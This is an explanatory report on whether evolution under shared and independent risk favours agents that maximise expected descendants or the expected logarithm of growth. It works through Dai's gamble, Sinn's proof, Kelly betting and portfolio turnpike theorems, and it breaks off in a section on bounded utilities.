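# Whether Evolution Favours Risk-Neutral Agents or Agents That Maximise Log Growth

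## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Theories of the evolution of risk preferences try to use natural selection to explain how willing organisms should be to gamble. Where an animal nests, what it stores and how far it roams for food all affect how many of its young survive, but luck also plays a large part. If offspring inherit a tendency to choose one way rather than another, the tendencies that multiply fastest become common. It is hard to say which tendency multiplies fastest when the results of each choice are uncertain. One answer is that selection favours agents that maximise their expected number of descendants and are indifferent to risk as such. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, has defended a version of this view. The economist Robin Hanson and others reply that growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so selection favours agents that maximise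 the expected logarithm of growth. Such agents turn down some gambles that would raise their expected number of descendants.

An "agent" in this debate need not think about descendants. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, points out that people eat because they feel hungry and rest because they feel tired, without thinking about refuelling or repairing the body. He calls these surrogate preferences. A plant has none, but it can also inherit a way of responding to chance. The theories therefore compare lineages, where a lineage is all the descendants that carry one inherited way of choosing. The simplest models leave out sex, so every offspring chooses exactly as its single parent did.

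### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

Economists usually describe choice under risk with expected utility. Each possible outcome has a number, its utility, and a gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule in 1944 from a short list of axioms about consistent choice. The axioms don't specify the utility of each outcome, and an agent's attitude to risk depends on how utility rises with the size of the outcome.

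An agent is risk-neutral if its utility is proportional to its number of offspring, so that 1,000 offspring count for ten times as much as 100. It ranks gambles by their arithmetic mean, the probability-weighted average, and ignores how widely the outcomes spread. If each extra offspring adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and will accept a lower average in return for less spread.

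A log utility curve flattens at a particular rate, so that equal ratios add equal utility. Going from 10 to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and a halving exactly cancels a doubling. Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility for money in 1738, and Sinn quotes his reasoning that a ducat means as much to someone with 100,000 ducats as half a ducat means to someone with 50,000.

Risk neutrality and log utility both belong to the power utility family, x^γ/γ. An agent with γ = 1 is risk-neutral. As γ falls towards 0, the agent's choices approach those of log utility, and when γ is below 0, the agent is more cautious than one with log utility.

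Whether an agent is risk-neutral can depend on whether its utility is defined over resources or offspring. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, write expected offspring as a function of the resources a parent obtains. Where that function flattens, because a second carcass feeds fewer additional young than the first, selection produces caution about food even in an animal that is risk-neutral about offspring. Nobody in the dispute denies this. They disagree about gambles over offspring, or over the growth of the lineage, after any such diminishing returns have been taken into account. Sinn moves between wealth and offspring by assuming that they are proportional.

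An agent might also value outcomes over different spans of time. Its final-outcome utility is how it values the total at the end of the whole process, however many generations away that is. Its per-period utility is how it values one period's growth factor, the number by which the lineage's size is multiplied in that period. An agent acts in the present period, so its behaviour reflects its per-period utility. The two utilities can differ in shape. Even if a lineage's final-outcome utility is linear in its final size, that doesn't settle how it should gamble this year, because the value of this year's result depends on what later years multiply it by.

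### One gamble, two averages

This report uses one numerical example for all the theoretical cases. The computer engineer Wei Dai devised it in a comment on Hanson's blog post *Evolved Desires* (2008). In each period a creature chooses between a safe option, which gives it 100 offspring, and a risky one, which gives it either 1 or 1,000 with equal probability. The parent then drops out of the count, so the number of offspring is also the growth factor.

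| Option | Growth factor | Arithmetic mean | Expected log (base 10) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 for certain | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Risky | 1 or 1,000, equal chances | 500.5 | 1.5 | about 31.6 |

The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would give the same long-run growth as the varying one. For the risky option it is the square root of 1 × 1,000, or about 31.6. Its logarithm is the expected log growth factor, here 1.5, so ranking options by geometric mean or by expected log gives the same order, whatever the base of the logarithm. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky option because its expected growth factor is 500.5, compared with 100 for the safe one, while an agent with log utility takes the safe option because its expected log is 2, compared with 1.5.

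An agent with milder risk aversion can still make the risk-neutral choice. An agent with γ = ½, whose utility follows the square root of the outcome, would value the risky option the same as a sure 266 offspring and would still gamble. It would choose the safe option only if γ were below about 0.21.

Two generations are enough to show why both averages matter. Suppose every member of a lineage takes the risky option, and all members of the same generation get the same outcome. Starting from a single founder, the lineage numbers 1, 1,000, 1,000 or 1,000,000 after two generations, each with probability one quarter. The average of these is about 250,500, which is 500.5 squared. A lineage that plays safe numbers 10,000. The gambling lineage is therefore about 25 times as large on average, but it is smaller than the safe one in three cases out of four.

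Over more generations, the typical gambling lineage falls further behind the safe one, while the average size of a gambling lineage moves further ahead. After 30 generations the safe lineage has 10^60 members, and a gambling lineage with fifteen good generations and fifteen bad ones has 10^45. A gambling lineage needs more than twenty good generations out of thirty to overtake the safe one, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. Yet its average size over all possible histories is roughly 10^81, because the few histories with unusually many good generations produce lineages large enough to outweigh all the others. No real population could reach these sizes, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

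The arithmetic mean determines the average outcome because, when luck in one period is independent of luck in the next, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. The geometric mean determines the outcome in a typical single history. Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors into a sum, as Sinn explains, so the law of large numbers applies and the average of the logs settles close to its expected value over many periods. In almost any long history, a lineage taking the risky option will therefore have grown by a factor of about 31.6 per period.

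### Shared and independent risk

All of this assumed shared risk, also called aggregate or correlated risk, which has the same outcome for every member of a lineage in a given period. Independent, or idiosyncratic, risk affects each member separately. Robson and Robalino compare shared risk to one giant coin that decides the outcome for everybody, and independent risk to coins that individuals flip for themselves.

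If all 1,000 members of a lineage choose the risky option, each has an even chance of leaving one offspring or a thousand, whether one coin decides for all of them or each flips its own. With one coin, the next generation numbers either 1,000 or 1,000,000. With separate coins, about half the members leave one offspring and half leave a thousand, so the next generation numbers about 500,500. The average per member still varies a little, with a standard deviation of about 16 around 500.5, but the lineage as a whole faces almost no risk.

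This protection depends on having many members, so a lineage with one founder lacks it, because that founder's luck is the whole lineage's luck, whichever kind of coin it flips. Most natural risks are also partly shared and partly individual. A hard winter hits every animal in a valley, but some find food and others do not. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, therefore describes risk in two layers, a shared environment and a separate gamble for each individual within it.

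In Sinn's model, members of the same lineage always have the same luck, but the luck of rival lineages may or may not be correlated.

### What it means for selection to favour a preference

People who say that evolution favours a particular attitude to risk may mean any of three claims, which have conflicting implications for the gamble above.

They may mean that the attitude leads to the highest expected numbers. By that standard the risky option is better whether risk is shared or independent, since its mean of 500.5 is the larger in both cases. The philosopher William Cooper used expected offspring as his criterion in a 1987 paper on the evolutionary roots of decision theory. In his model, though, as Robson describes it, one type has the most expected offspring in every environment, so the criterion never conflicts with the geometric mean.

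They may mean instead that the attitude almost surely outnumbers its rivals. Sinn defines a weaker and a stronger version of this idea, both of which must hold with a probability approaching 1. A preference has higher selective quality than another if it leads to the larger population in the long run, and it is selectively dominant if every rival's population shrinks to zero relative to its own. Under shared risk, the safe option wins by this standard, and Sinn's theorem shows that log utility also wins against any preference that leads to a lower expected log growth factor. He rejects expected numbers as a criterion because the distribution of final sizes is so lopsided that the ratio of two *expected* populations can go to zero while the ratio of the populations themselves does not.

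Or they may mean that the attitude is the most likely to leave any descendants. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler built a model on this standard in 1986. In it, an individual takes a gamble in each period, dies if its wealth runs out, and tries to maximise its probability of surviving to the end. By this standard, the two options in Dai's gamble tie, because even the bad outcome leaves one offspring. If the bad outcome left none, the safe option would win. The risky option would still have a mean of 500, but under shared risk a lineage that took it every time would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten periods.

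Survival alone is a crude standard, however, because it does not separate a lineage that leaves one offspring per head from one that leaves a hundred if both are certain to continue. Sinn observes that if every lineage runs at least some fixed risk of extinction in each period, all of them eventually die out, though the careful ones do so later. Survival is decisive only when one lineage avoids the danger altogether, because it then outlasts any rival that accepts a fixed risk in each period, however fast the rival grows.

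All of these standards are mathematically valid, including the average over all possible histories and the probability of being ahead in the one history that occurs. But a biologist who surveys living species sees the results of a single history, so outnumbering is the more natural standard for explaining the preferences that organisms now have.

### How the dispute arose

In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list on 15 April 1997, Hanson asked whether our descendants will want what we want. He cited a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in which selection among investors favours log utility of wealth. He expected creatures that reproduce sexually to be only slightly risk-averse, except in small genetic populations.

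Less than three hours later, Hanson sent a second message under the same title to make this more precise. Citing a 1996 paper by the economist Arthur Robson, he now expected very little aversion to independent risks in a large population, but strong, log-utility aversion to risks correlated across that population. He suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague. A subscriber took risk aversion to mean a liking for government bonds. Hanson replied the next day, in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, that the optimal degree of risk aversion implies a certain risk premium, an extra return for bearing risk, and that what one should buy depends on the price.

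Hanson returned to the subject on his blog in December 2008. His post *Evolved Desires* is about futures in which many powers compete, and what selection would lead them to want. His answer was that they would have log preferences over present success wherever the risk is "global", his term in that post for risk shared by the members of a lineage.

The post quotes Shulman's objection that a lineage's utility should be close to linear in the share of accessible resources it finally obtains. When Hanson referred him to the literature, Shulman replied that the main proof relies on infinitely many trials, whereas he was discussing a finite history with a limit on reproductive success. Hanson answered that final success is the product of many short-term factors, so most preferences over the final total lead to roughly log utility over each factor.

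Dai offered his gamble as a counterexample to that last step, because a creature whose utility is linear in its final total should take the risky option every time. But he accepted Sinn's mathematics and agreed that under shared risk the safe choice will very probably leave the larger population. He concluded that evolution selects strategies rather than utility functions, and that these strategies tend to maximise expected descendants when risks are independent and expected log descendants when risks are shared. Hanson replied that any risk can be split into a correlated and an uncorrelated part. He thought it was already clear how preferences treat the uncorrelated part, so a model of fully correlated risk seemed to him the right place to study the rest.

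## Two lineages facing the same good and bad years

Two lineages start with one founder each. Every member of the first takes the risky option in every period, and every member of the second takes the safe one. Each period, a single independent coin toss decides the result for the whole risky lineage. Neither lineage has a size limit. After T periods, the safe lineage has 100^T members. The risky lineage has 1,000^k members, where k is the number of good periods, and its expected size is 500.5^T.

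On average, the risky lineage gains on the safe one by a factor of about 5 every period. But it is ahead only if 1,000^k is larger than 100^T, which requires more than two-thirds of the periods to be good. A fair coin makes about half of them good, and a proportion above two-thirds becomes less likely as the number of periods grows.

| Periods | Safe lineage | Risky lineage, average over all histories | Risky lineage, half the periods good | Chance that the risky lineage is ahead |
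|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^27 | 10^15 | 17% |
| 30 | 10^60 | 10^81 | 10^45 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 10^200 | 10^270 | 10^150 | 0.04% |
| 3,000 | 10^6,000 | 10^8,098 | 10^4,500 | about 2.5 × 10^−76 |

Dai's original example ran for 3,000 periods. The risky lineage is ahead at the end only if at least 2,001 of them are good, which has a binomial probability of about 2.5 × 10^−76. Yet the risky lineage's average size is about 10^2,098 times that of the safe lineage.

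### Where the large average comes from

The good and bad outcomes are equally likely in each period, but the good one adds 1,000 times as much to the average. Most of the average therefore comes from histories in which about 99.9 per cent of periods are good. Over 30 periods, the history with no bad periods supplies 97 per cent of the average, and its probability is less than one in a billion. Over 3,000 periods, the history with no bad periods supplies only about 5 per cent, because so many other histories have just a few bad periods. Histories with at most ten bad periods supply more than 99.9 per cent of the average, and their combined probability is about 10^−875.

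Population biologists have studied the same effect. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches 1. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, repeats their example of a population that each year has a 90 per cent chance of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance of shrinking to 0.3 of its size. The arithmetic mean of these factors is 1.02, but the geometric mean is about 0.966. After 1,000 years the average size is about 400 million times the starting size, but a population with the usual mix of years has shrunk by a factor of about 10^15 and so has died out. If we imagine a very large number of such populations, as Sober suggests, almost all of them disappear, a few become huge, and the average size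 still grows by 2 per cent a year.

Simulations with whole individuals show the same pattern. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) started populations with 100 members and ran each case 10,000 times. In one set of runs, they kept the arithmetic mean growth factor at 1.005 and the good growth factor at 1.29, so making good generations more common also made the bad ones worse. When more than half of the generations were good, extinction was almost certain. The average population size still grew because a few exceptional runs raised the average. Populations with the same geometric mean could also have different chances of surviving 100 generations. The geometric mean therefore describes a lineage's typical growth but doesn't determine its chance of surviving to a given date.

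### A general proof

In 1993 Sinn and Alfons Weichenrieder used the law of large numbers to argue that maximising the expected log growth factor has the highest selective quality. They also made the stronger claim that it is selectively dominant. This claim is stronger because a lineage that was always exactly twice as large as its rival would have higher selective quality without making the rival rare. Robson adopted the claim, but according to Sinn nobody had published a proof. Sinn had written one in the 1990s and mislaid it, and he published it in 2003 after Weichenrieder found a photocopy of the page proofs.

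The proof compares lineage A, which maximises the expected log growth factor in every period, with lineage B, which follows some other rule and makes different choices.

1. Take the logarithm of A's size divided by B's size. After T periods, this log ratio is the log of the starting ratio plus the difference between the two log growth factors in each period.
2. Suppose that A's expected log growth factor is higher than B's by at least d + s in every period, where d and s are fixed positive numbers. Let X be the log ratio minus sT. The expected value of X is then at least dT plus the log of the starting ratio. If B started out larger, that last term is negative, but dT eventually outgrows it.
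3. Suppose also that the variance of the difference in log growth factors is never more than v in any period. Because luck in one period is independent of luck in the next, the variances add up, and the variance of X is at most vT.
4. Apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far below its mean. The probability of falling short by some distance is at most the variance divided by the square of that distance. For X to be zero or negative, it must fall short by its whole mean. If the lineages start equal, the probability of this is at most vT/(dT)², or v/(d²T), and it goes to zero as T increases.
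5. Whenever X is positive, B's size divided by A's is less than e^(−sT). B's relative size is therefore below a limit that itself shrinks to zero, with a probability that approaches 1.

In base-10 logarithms, the safe lineage's expected log growth factor in Dai's gamble is higher by 0.5 in every period, and the variance of the difference is 2.25. If d and s are both 0.25, the chance that the risky lineage is at least 10^(−T/4) times the size of the safe one is at most 36/T. After 3,000 periods, there is therefore at least a 98.8 per cent chance that the risky lineage is less than 10^−750 times the size of the safe one. The true probability is much closer to 1. Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound because it uses only the mean and the variance, but this also makes it applicable to many different gambles.

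The proof works because the expected lead grows in proportion to T, while the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of T. Sinn stresses that growth is multiplicative, so a poor result in one generation makes every later generation smaller than it would otherwise have been. If a generation instead takes many independent gambles whose results add up, gains and losses tend to offset each other, and the case for caution weakens or disappears.

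### What the proof requires

The printed proof contains a slip. Its third step needs a limit on the variance of the difference between the *logarithms* of the growth factors, but Sinn states the limit for the growth factors themselves and then uses it as if it applied to their logarithms.

A counterexample shows that the printed condition is too weak. In it, periods are numbered from 2 upwards, and A's growth factor is always 2. B's growth factor is also 2, except that in period t there is a 1/t² chance of a disaster that divides it by e^(t²). The expected natural logarithm of B's growth factor is therefore exactly 1 lower than A's in every period. The growth factors never differ by more than 2, so the printed variance condition holds. But disasters become rare so quickly that B has an even chance of never suffering one, in which case it stays level with A for ever.

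A limit on the variance of the logarithms rules out this case, where the variance grows with the square of t. The proof is sound with that correction. Dai's gamble meets the corrected condition, as does any set of gambles whose growth factors always lie between two fixed positive numbers.

The other assumptions matter more for biology. Luck must be independent from one period to the next, so that the variances can be added. No growth factor can be zero, because a lineage that dies out cannot recover. All members of a lineage must share the same luck.

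Rivals must also keep making choices with lower expected log growth, so that the gap persists. Given Dai's pair of options, every agent with γ below about 0.21 chooses the safe one, as an agent with log utility does. Their lineages grow equally fast, and selection favours neither until they face gambles on which their choices differ.

If the safe option gave 20 offspring instead of 100, an agent with log utility would gamble, because the risky option's geometric mean of 31.6 is higher than 20. An agent with γ = −1 would still play safe, because it values the risky option the same as a sure 2 offspring. Its lineage would typically fall behind the log-utility agent's by a factor of about 1.6 per period. Selection under shared risk therefore also works against lineages that are too cautious.

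How long the safe lineage takes to pull ahead depends on the gamble. If the safe option gave 35 offspring, its geometric mean would still be higher, but only slightly. Its expected lead, measured in logarithms, would take more than 1,100 periods to equal one standard deviation, and even then the risky lineage would have about a one in six chance of being ahead. Sinn accepts that risk neutrality may be fairly close to the best rule compared with most others, but he thinks it must have lost out eventually. When the options are nearly equal, the environment could change before that happens.

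Sinn also argues that blind selection could have produced creatures that obey the axioms of expected utility theory, because maximising expected log growth is a form of expected utility maximisation. He suggests that well-known violations of those axioms in experiments reflect the unnatural setting of the laboratory. But his theorem concerns the growth that results from choices, so a rule of thumb that led to the same choices in an organism's usual environment would do equally well, and it might still violate the axioms in unfamiliar situations.

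The title of Sinn's paper refers to separate evidence from the study of sensation. Ernst Weber found in the 1830s that people notice an increase in a weight on the hand only when it reaches a constant fraction of the weight already there. Gustav Fechner later inferred that sensation follows the logarithm of the stimulus. Sinn had earlier argued that a logarithmic scale of sensation would not by itself make attitudes to risk logarithmic, since two people with the same sensations could still accept different amounts of risk. After proving his theorem, he thought the case for log utility was stronger than he had believed, but he could not say whether the logarithms in sensation and utility have a common cause.

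### The earlier results on gambling

The mathematics of growth under shared risk had appeared decades earlier in work on gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. Suppose each tip is right 60 per cent of the time. If he bets everything on every tip, his expected capital grows by 20 per cent per bet, faster than under any other plan. But a single wrong tip ruins him, and his chance of having any money left after ten bets is about 0.6 per cent.

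Kelly proposed that a gambler bet the fraction of his capital that maximises its expected logarithm. At even money, this fraction is the probability that the tip is right minus the probability that it is wrong, or 20 per cent in this example. The gambler's money then typically grows by about 2 per cent per bet. Kelly found that a gambler who bets this fraction will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. He accepted that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the best plan would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with ruin.

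Kelly uses the logarithm because logarithms of capital add up over repeated bets, not because it represents the gambler's feelings about money. He also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler's gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. Over many weeks he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Repetition therefore favours log utility only when each period's result becomes the stake for the next, as it does when offspring become parents.

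Kelly compared only gamblers who stick to a fixed way of dividing their money. Breiman's 1961 paper, *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to strategies that change with the results of earlier bets. For any rival strategy, Breiman added up how far its expected log growth falls short of the maximum on each play. If that sum is infinite, the ratio of the log-growth maximiser's fortune to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the ratio stays finite.

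This is selective dominance under another name, and it is stronger than the 2003 theorem in two respects. It allows the rival's shortfall to shrink from one play to the next, as long as the total is infinite. It also describes the whole course of almost every history, whereas the 2003 proof gives a probability for each date separately. Sinn cites Breiman's paper but says that the gambling literature does not refer to strict selective dominance. That literature does not use the term, but Breiman had already proved the result for gamblers who repeat the same game.

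Breiman's theorem doesn't apply directly to the two lineages, however, because it assumes that a gambler can split his money among several bets in any proportions. In Dai's example, each lineage puts all of its members into one option, and a lineage that divided its members between the two options could outgrow both. The strong law of large numbers is enough to compare the two undivided lineages. It implies that the average difference between their base-10 log growth factors almost surely approaches 0.5 per period, so the safe lineage eventually takes the lead and never loses it again.

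### If every possible history exists

All these theorems describe what almost surely happens in one history. In the comments on *Evolved Desires*, Dai set aside what would follow from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch, which has a weight equal to the outcome's probability. If luck in each period ultimately depends on quantum events, every history of the two lineages exists, including the one with 3,000 good periods.

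The expected size of the risky lineage, 500.5^T, is now the weighted total of members that exist, rather than an average over histories that mostly never happen. After 30 periods, the risky lineage contains all but about one in 10^21 of the two lineages' members, counted across the branches by weight. Someone who thinks that evolutionary success depends on total numbers could therefore object that evolution favours risk neutrality after all.

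The objection requires enough histories, and separate populations in one universe could supply them over a short span. Suppose that fifty planets each had one lineage of each kind and their own luck. After 30 periods, the risky lineage would be ahead on one planet on average. It would be at least 1,000 times as large as the safe lineage there, enough to outweigh the safe lineages on all fifty planets together. After 3,000 periods, though, it would take about 4 × 10^75 planets to expect one such case, a limit that many-worlds physics removes.

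Even so, the safe lineage is larger in histories that carry almost all of the weight. The total favours the risky lineage only because it counts histories with enormous populations more heavily. The risky lineage's *share* of the population within each history, averaged by weight, is about 3.5 per cent after 30 periods and falls towards zero over time. The existence of every history does not settle whether the total or the average share measures evolutionary success.

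Whether the other histories exist might still affect what a creature should expect to learn about itself. If it reasons as if it were drawn at random from the creatures in all the histories, it should expect to belong to the risky lineage, but it should then also expect about 99.9 per cent of past periods to have been good. Once it knows how many were good, it can ignore histories with different records. In any history in which fewer than two-thirds of the periods were good, the safe lineage is larger, and after many periods it is usually larger by an enormous factor. A creature that finds an ordinary mixture of good and bad periods in its past should therefore expect to belong to the safe lineage, whether or not the other histories exist.

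## A planner who values only the final total

The lineages in the last section each followed a fixed rule. A planner instead cares only about the size of its lineage at some distant date, and in each period it picks, for all the members at once, the option that best serves that goal. Hanson's strongest claim in *Evolved Desires* is about planners of this kind. He imagines creatures that care only about the fraction of the Hubble volume (roughly the observable universe) that their lineage will hold in a trillion years. He argues that, across a wide range of attitudes to the final total, such creatures will treat each short interval almost as an agent with log utility would.

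If he is right, much of the dispute with Shulman disappears. A creature could want the highest expected number of distant descendants, as Shulman supposes, and still be cautious about shared risk in every period, as Hanson supposes.

Hanson puts the claim in a formula:

U(∏r_t) = Σu(r_t)

Here r_t is the growth factor in period t. ∏ multiplies the growth factors of all N periods, so for a lineage with one founder the product is the final total. U is the planner's final-outcome utility, u is its per-period utility, and Σ adds up the per-period utilities. Hanson says he wrote the right-hand side as a sum because, if luck and choices are independent from one period to the next, the planner can maximise U by maximising the expected value of u(r_t) in each period separately. He then asserts, without giving a derivation in the post, that "most U(x) give u(x) near log(x) for N large".

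### Which utilities fit the formula

Taken literally, the formula holds for only one kind of utility. Suppose there are two periods and U(x) = x. Doubling the first growth factor from 100 to 200 adds 10,000 to the left-hand side if the second factor is 100, but 100,000 if the second factor is 1,000. It adds u(200) − u(100) to the right-hand side in both cases, so the two sides can't always match, as Dai pointed out in the comments.

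They match only if equal ratios always add equal utility, and the only continuous increasing functions with this property are the logarithm and versions of it with a different scale or starting point. So a planner that satisfies the formula exactly already had log utility over the final total, and its per-period utility is logarithmic for any number of periods.

But Hanson claimed only an approximation for large N, so a fairer question is how a planner with some other U would behave in each period. We can answer it by working backwards from the last period.

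If U(x) = x, the planner wants the highest expected total. In the last period it therefore chooses the risky option, which multiplies its current total by 500.5 on average instead of 100. In the period before, it knows that each member alive at the end of that period will become 500.5 members on average. This multiplies the value of both options by the same number, so the risky option is still better. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the planner is risk-neutral in all of them, however many there are.

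Dai made the same point in his comment without computing the full average. A lineage that always gambles gets 3,000 good periods with probability 0.5^3,000, and in that case it has 1,000^3,000 members. This history alone contributes 500^3,000 to the expected total, which is more than the safe option's 100^3,000. Hanson's reply didn't address this calculation.

Power utility behaves the same way. If U(x) = x^γ/γ, a planner with a current total of x values a growth factor of r at x^γ × r^γ/γ, times a positive constant that represents the later periods. Neither x nor the constant affects which option is better, so the planner ranks the options by the expected value of r^γ/γ, with the same exponent it applies to the final total.

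| Final-outcome utility | Sure growth factor worth as much as the risky option | Sure total worth as much as 30 risky periods | Choice in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 1) | 500.5 | about 10^81 | Risky |
| Square root (γ = ½) | 266 | about 6 × 10^72 | Risky |
| Log (the limit γ = 0) | 31.6 | about 10^45 | Safe |
| γ = −1 | 2 | about 10^9 | Safe |

Thirty safe periods produce 10^60 members. The linear and square-root planners value thirty gambles far above that, and the other two value them far below it. Adding periods makes these differences larger but doesn't change any planner's choice. The dividing line stays at γ of about 0.21 for every horizon.

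*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, a paper on gambling models in biology, gives the parallel result for a gambler like Kelly's. If he wants the highest expected wealth, he should bet everything on one horse, no matter how many races remain.

### Why more periods do not cancel the risk

Hanson's claim has some intuitive appeal. Average log growth settles close to its expected value over many periods, so it would seem that a planner with a long horizon could ignore the spread and choose the highest expected log growth.

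But the final total depends on the sum of the logs, and the variance of that sum over N periods is N times the variance for one period. When the risk in each period is small, a planner with power utility ranks options by approximately the mean of the log growth factor plus γ/2 times its variance. Both terms grow in proportion to N, so the variance matters as much over a thousand periods as over one, except when γ is zero and the variance term disappears.

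For a linear planner, γ is 1 and the variance counts in favour of an option. Unusually good luck adds far more descendants than equally unusual bad luck removes, so a planner that is indifferent to spread in the number of descendants prefers more spread in the logarithm of that number.

The central limit theorem implies that the log of the total is approximately normally distributed after many periods, but it is a related mistake to choose a strategy as if the total were exactly log-normal. The economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson warned against this in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (1972). The approximation is accurate for typical histories, but a linear planner's expected utility comes almost entirely from rare ones, where it can be far off. In Dai's gamble, a log-normal distribution with the same mean and variance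 of logs as the risky option would have an average growth factor of about 12,300 per period. The true average is 500.5, and the risky option can never produce more than 1,000.

### When a planner can take one period at a time

Part of Hanson's formula does apply to the planners in the table. They can all make the best choice for the whole future by treating each period as if it were the last. Economists call such a choice myopic, though the term isn't a criticism here.

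Jan Mossin found this property in 1968 for investors with constant relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when the total rises by 1%. It equals −xU″(x)/U′(x), where x is the total, U′ is the slope of the utility curve and U″ is the rate at which that slope changes. For power utility it is 1 − γ at every total, so it is 0 for a risk-neutral planner and 1 for one with log utility.

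*Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* recounts that Merton and Samuelson each studied a consumer with constant relative risk aversion in 1969. If investment returns have the same odds in every period, independent of earlier periods, this consumer keeps a constant fraction of wealth in the risky asset. The fraction depends on the consumer's risk aversion but not on the horizon, so a long horizon is no reason to move towards the fraction that log utility would recommend.

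Tesfatsion's *Global optimality of myopic economic decisions* gives general conditions under which myopic choice is best overall, covering several cases that include Mossin's model. It also gives an upper bound on what a decision-maker can lose by maximising each period's expected return separately when those conditions fail. The bound rises with uncertainty and falls as returns in different periods become more positively correlated.

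With log utility, the planner's goal is a sum of one term per period, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other. The planner can therefore ignore later periods even if this year's luck helps predict next year's, as long as its present choice doesn't alter its later options. Planners with other power utilities may need to adjust their present choices in such an environment. So log utility separates the periods more completely than any other, but that gives a planner with a different goal no reason to adopt it.

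### What a distant horizon does change

Most conceivable utility functions are neither linear nor power functions, and for these the horizon can matter. Two example planners each start with one founder and face Dai's gamble. The first has the utility log₁₀x + √x/1,000. This is nearly the same as log utility at small totals, but once the total reaches the millions, further growth adds to utility mainly through the square-root term. The second has the utility log₁₀(x + 1,000), which is nearly linear at small totals and nearly logarithmic at large ones.

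The table gives the expected utility of each opening choice, assuming that the planner makes the best choices in any later periods.

| Periods left | First planner: safe | First planner: risky | Second planner: safe | Second planner: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 7.88 | 9.33 | 6.00 | 5.54 |

With one or two periods left, the first planner plays safe and the second gambles. With three periods left, they swap. As Hanson predicted, a longer horizon makes the second planner act as if it had log utility. The first planner acts that way over the shorter horizons but stops at three periods, because it can then expect totals at which the square-root term dominates.

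Turnpike theorems describe this pattern for investors. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, trace them to Mossin's 1968 paper. Mossin worked with utilities for which −U′(x)/U″(x) is a straight line, a class that includes the second planner's. He suspected that his results extended to arbitrary utility functions but thought generalising them would not be easy. Hayne Leland extended them to larger classes in 1972 and coined the name "portfolio turnpike". The name compares investors with different utilities, who may follow the same policy while the horizon is far off, to drivers from different towns who may use the same turnpike for most of a long journey. Stephen Ross and Nils Hakansson added more cases in 1974.

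The theorems compare an investor who has a general utility U with one who has power utility. The main condition on preferences is that the slope of U becomes proportional to the slope of x^γ/γ as wealth grows without limit. The market must also keep growing. In the version that Guasoni and colleagues prove, the safe asset's value eventually exceeds any bound, which moves the investor into the range of wealth where the two utilities are similar. As the horizon lengthens, the best portfolio under U then approaches the best portfolio under power utility.

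Earlier proofs relied on returns that were independent over time or on markets in which investors could trade away every risk. Guasoni and colleagues needed neither for their most general theorem, but in it they measure convergence using probabilities that change with the horizon. For log utility, these are the ordinary probabilities, and the convergence covers the whole period up to the horizon. For other power utilities, they needed extra assumptions to prove convergence in ordinary probabilities, and this convergence covers an initial period of fixed length.

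The limiting policy depends on U's shape at very high totals. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, found that an investor's policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases, though the "if" part has important qualifications. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires relative risk aversion to converge to 1, as the second planner's does. The first planner's converges to ½, and if a utility's relative risk aversion keeps rising and falling, the policy may never settle.

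These theorems come closer than anything else in the literature to Hanson's claim, but they replace "near log" with "near some power utility". They give no reason to think that most goals belong to the log case. If anything, a planner whose goal mixes several attitudes to risk tends to act on the least risk-averse of them. Guasoni and colleagues apply their results to a retirement fund manager who maximises the weighted welfare of all participants. Over a long horizon, the manager tends to act for the least risk-averse participants, because their utilities grow fastest at high wealth. The first planner's square-root term overtakes its log term for the same reason.

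A planner might also never get near the limit. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back proved a turnpike theorem without assuming independent returns, but they criticised the practical relevance of such theorems because convergence often takes too long to matter. Dai's gamble makes convergence look quick because totals grow at least a hundredfold in every safe period. A lineage that grows by 1 per cent a generation would need about 460 generations to grow a hundredfold.

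### Goals with an upper limit

A planner's utility might have an upper limit even if the total has none. Hanson's claim might seem most likely to hold for such a planner, because they gain almost nothing from the enormous totals that lead a linear planner to gamble.

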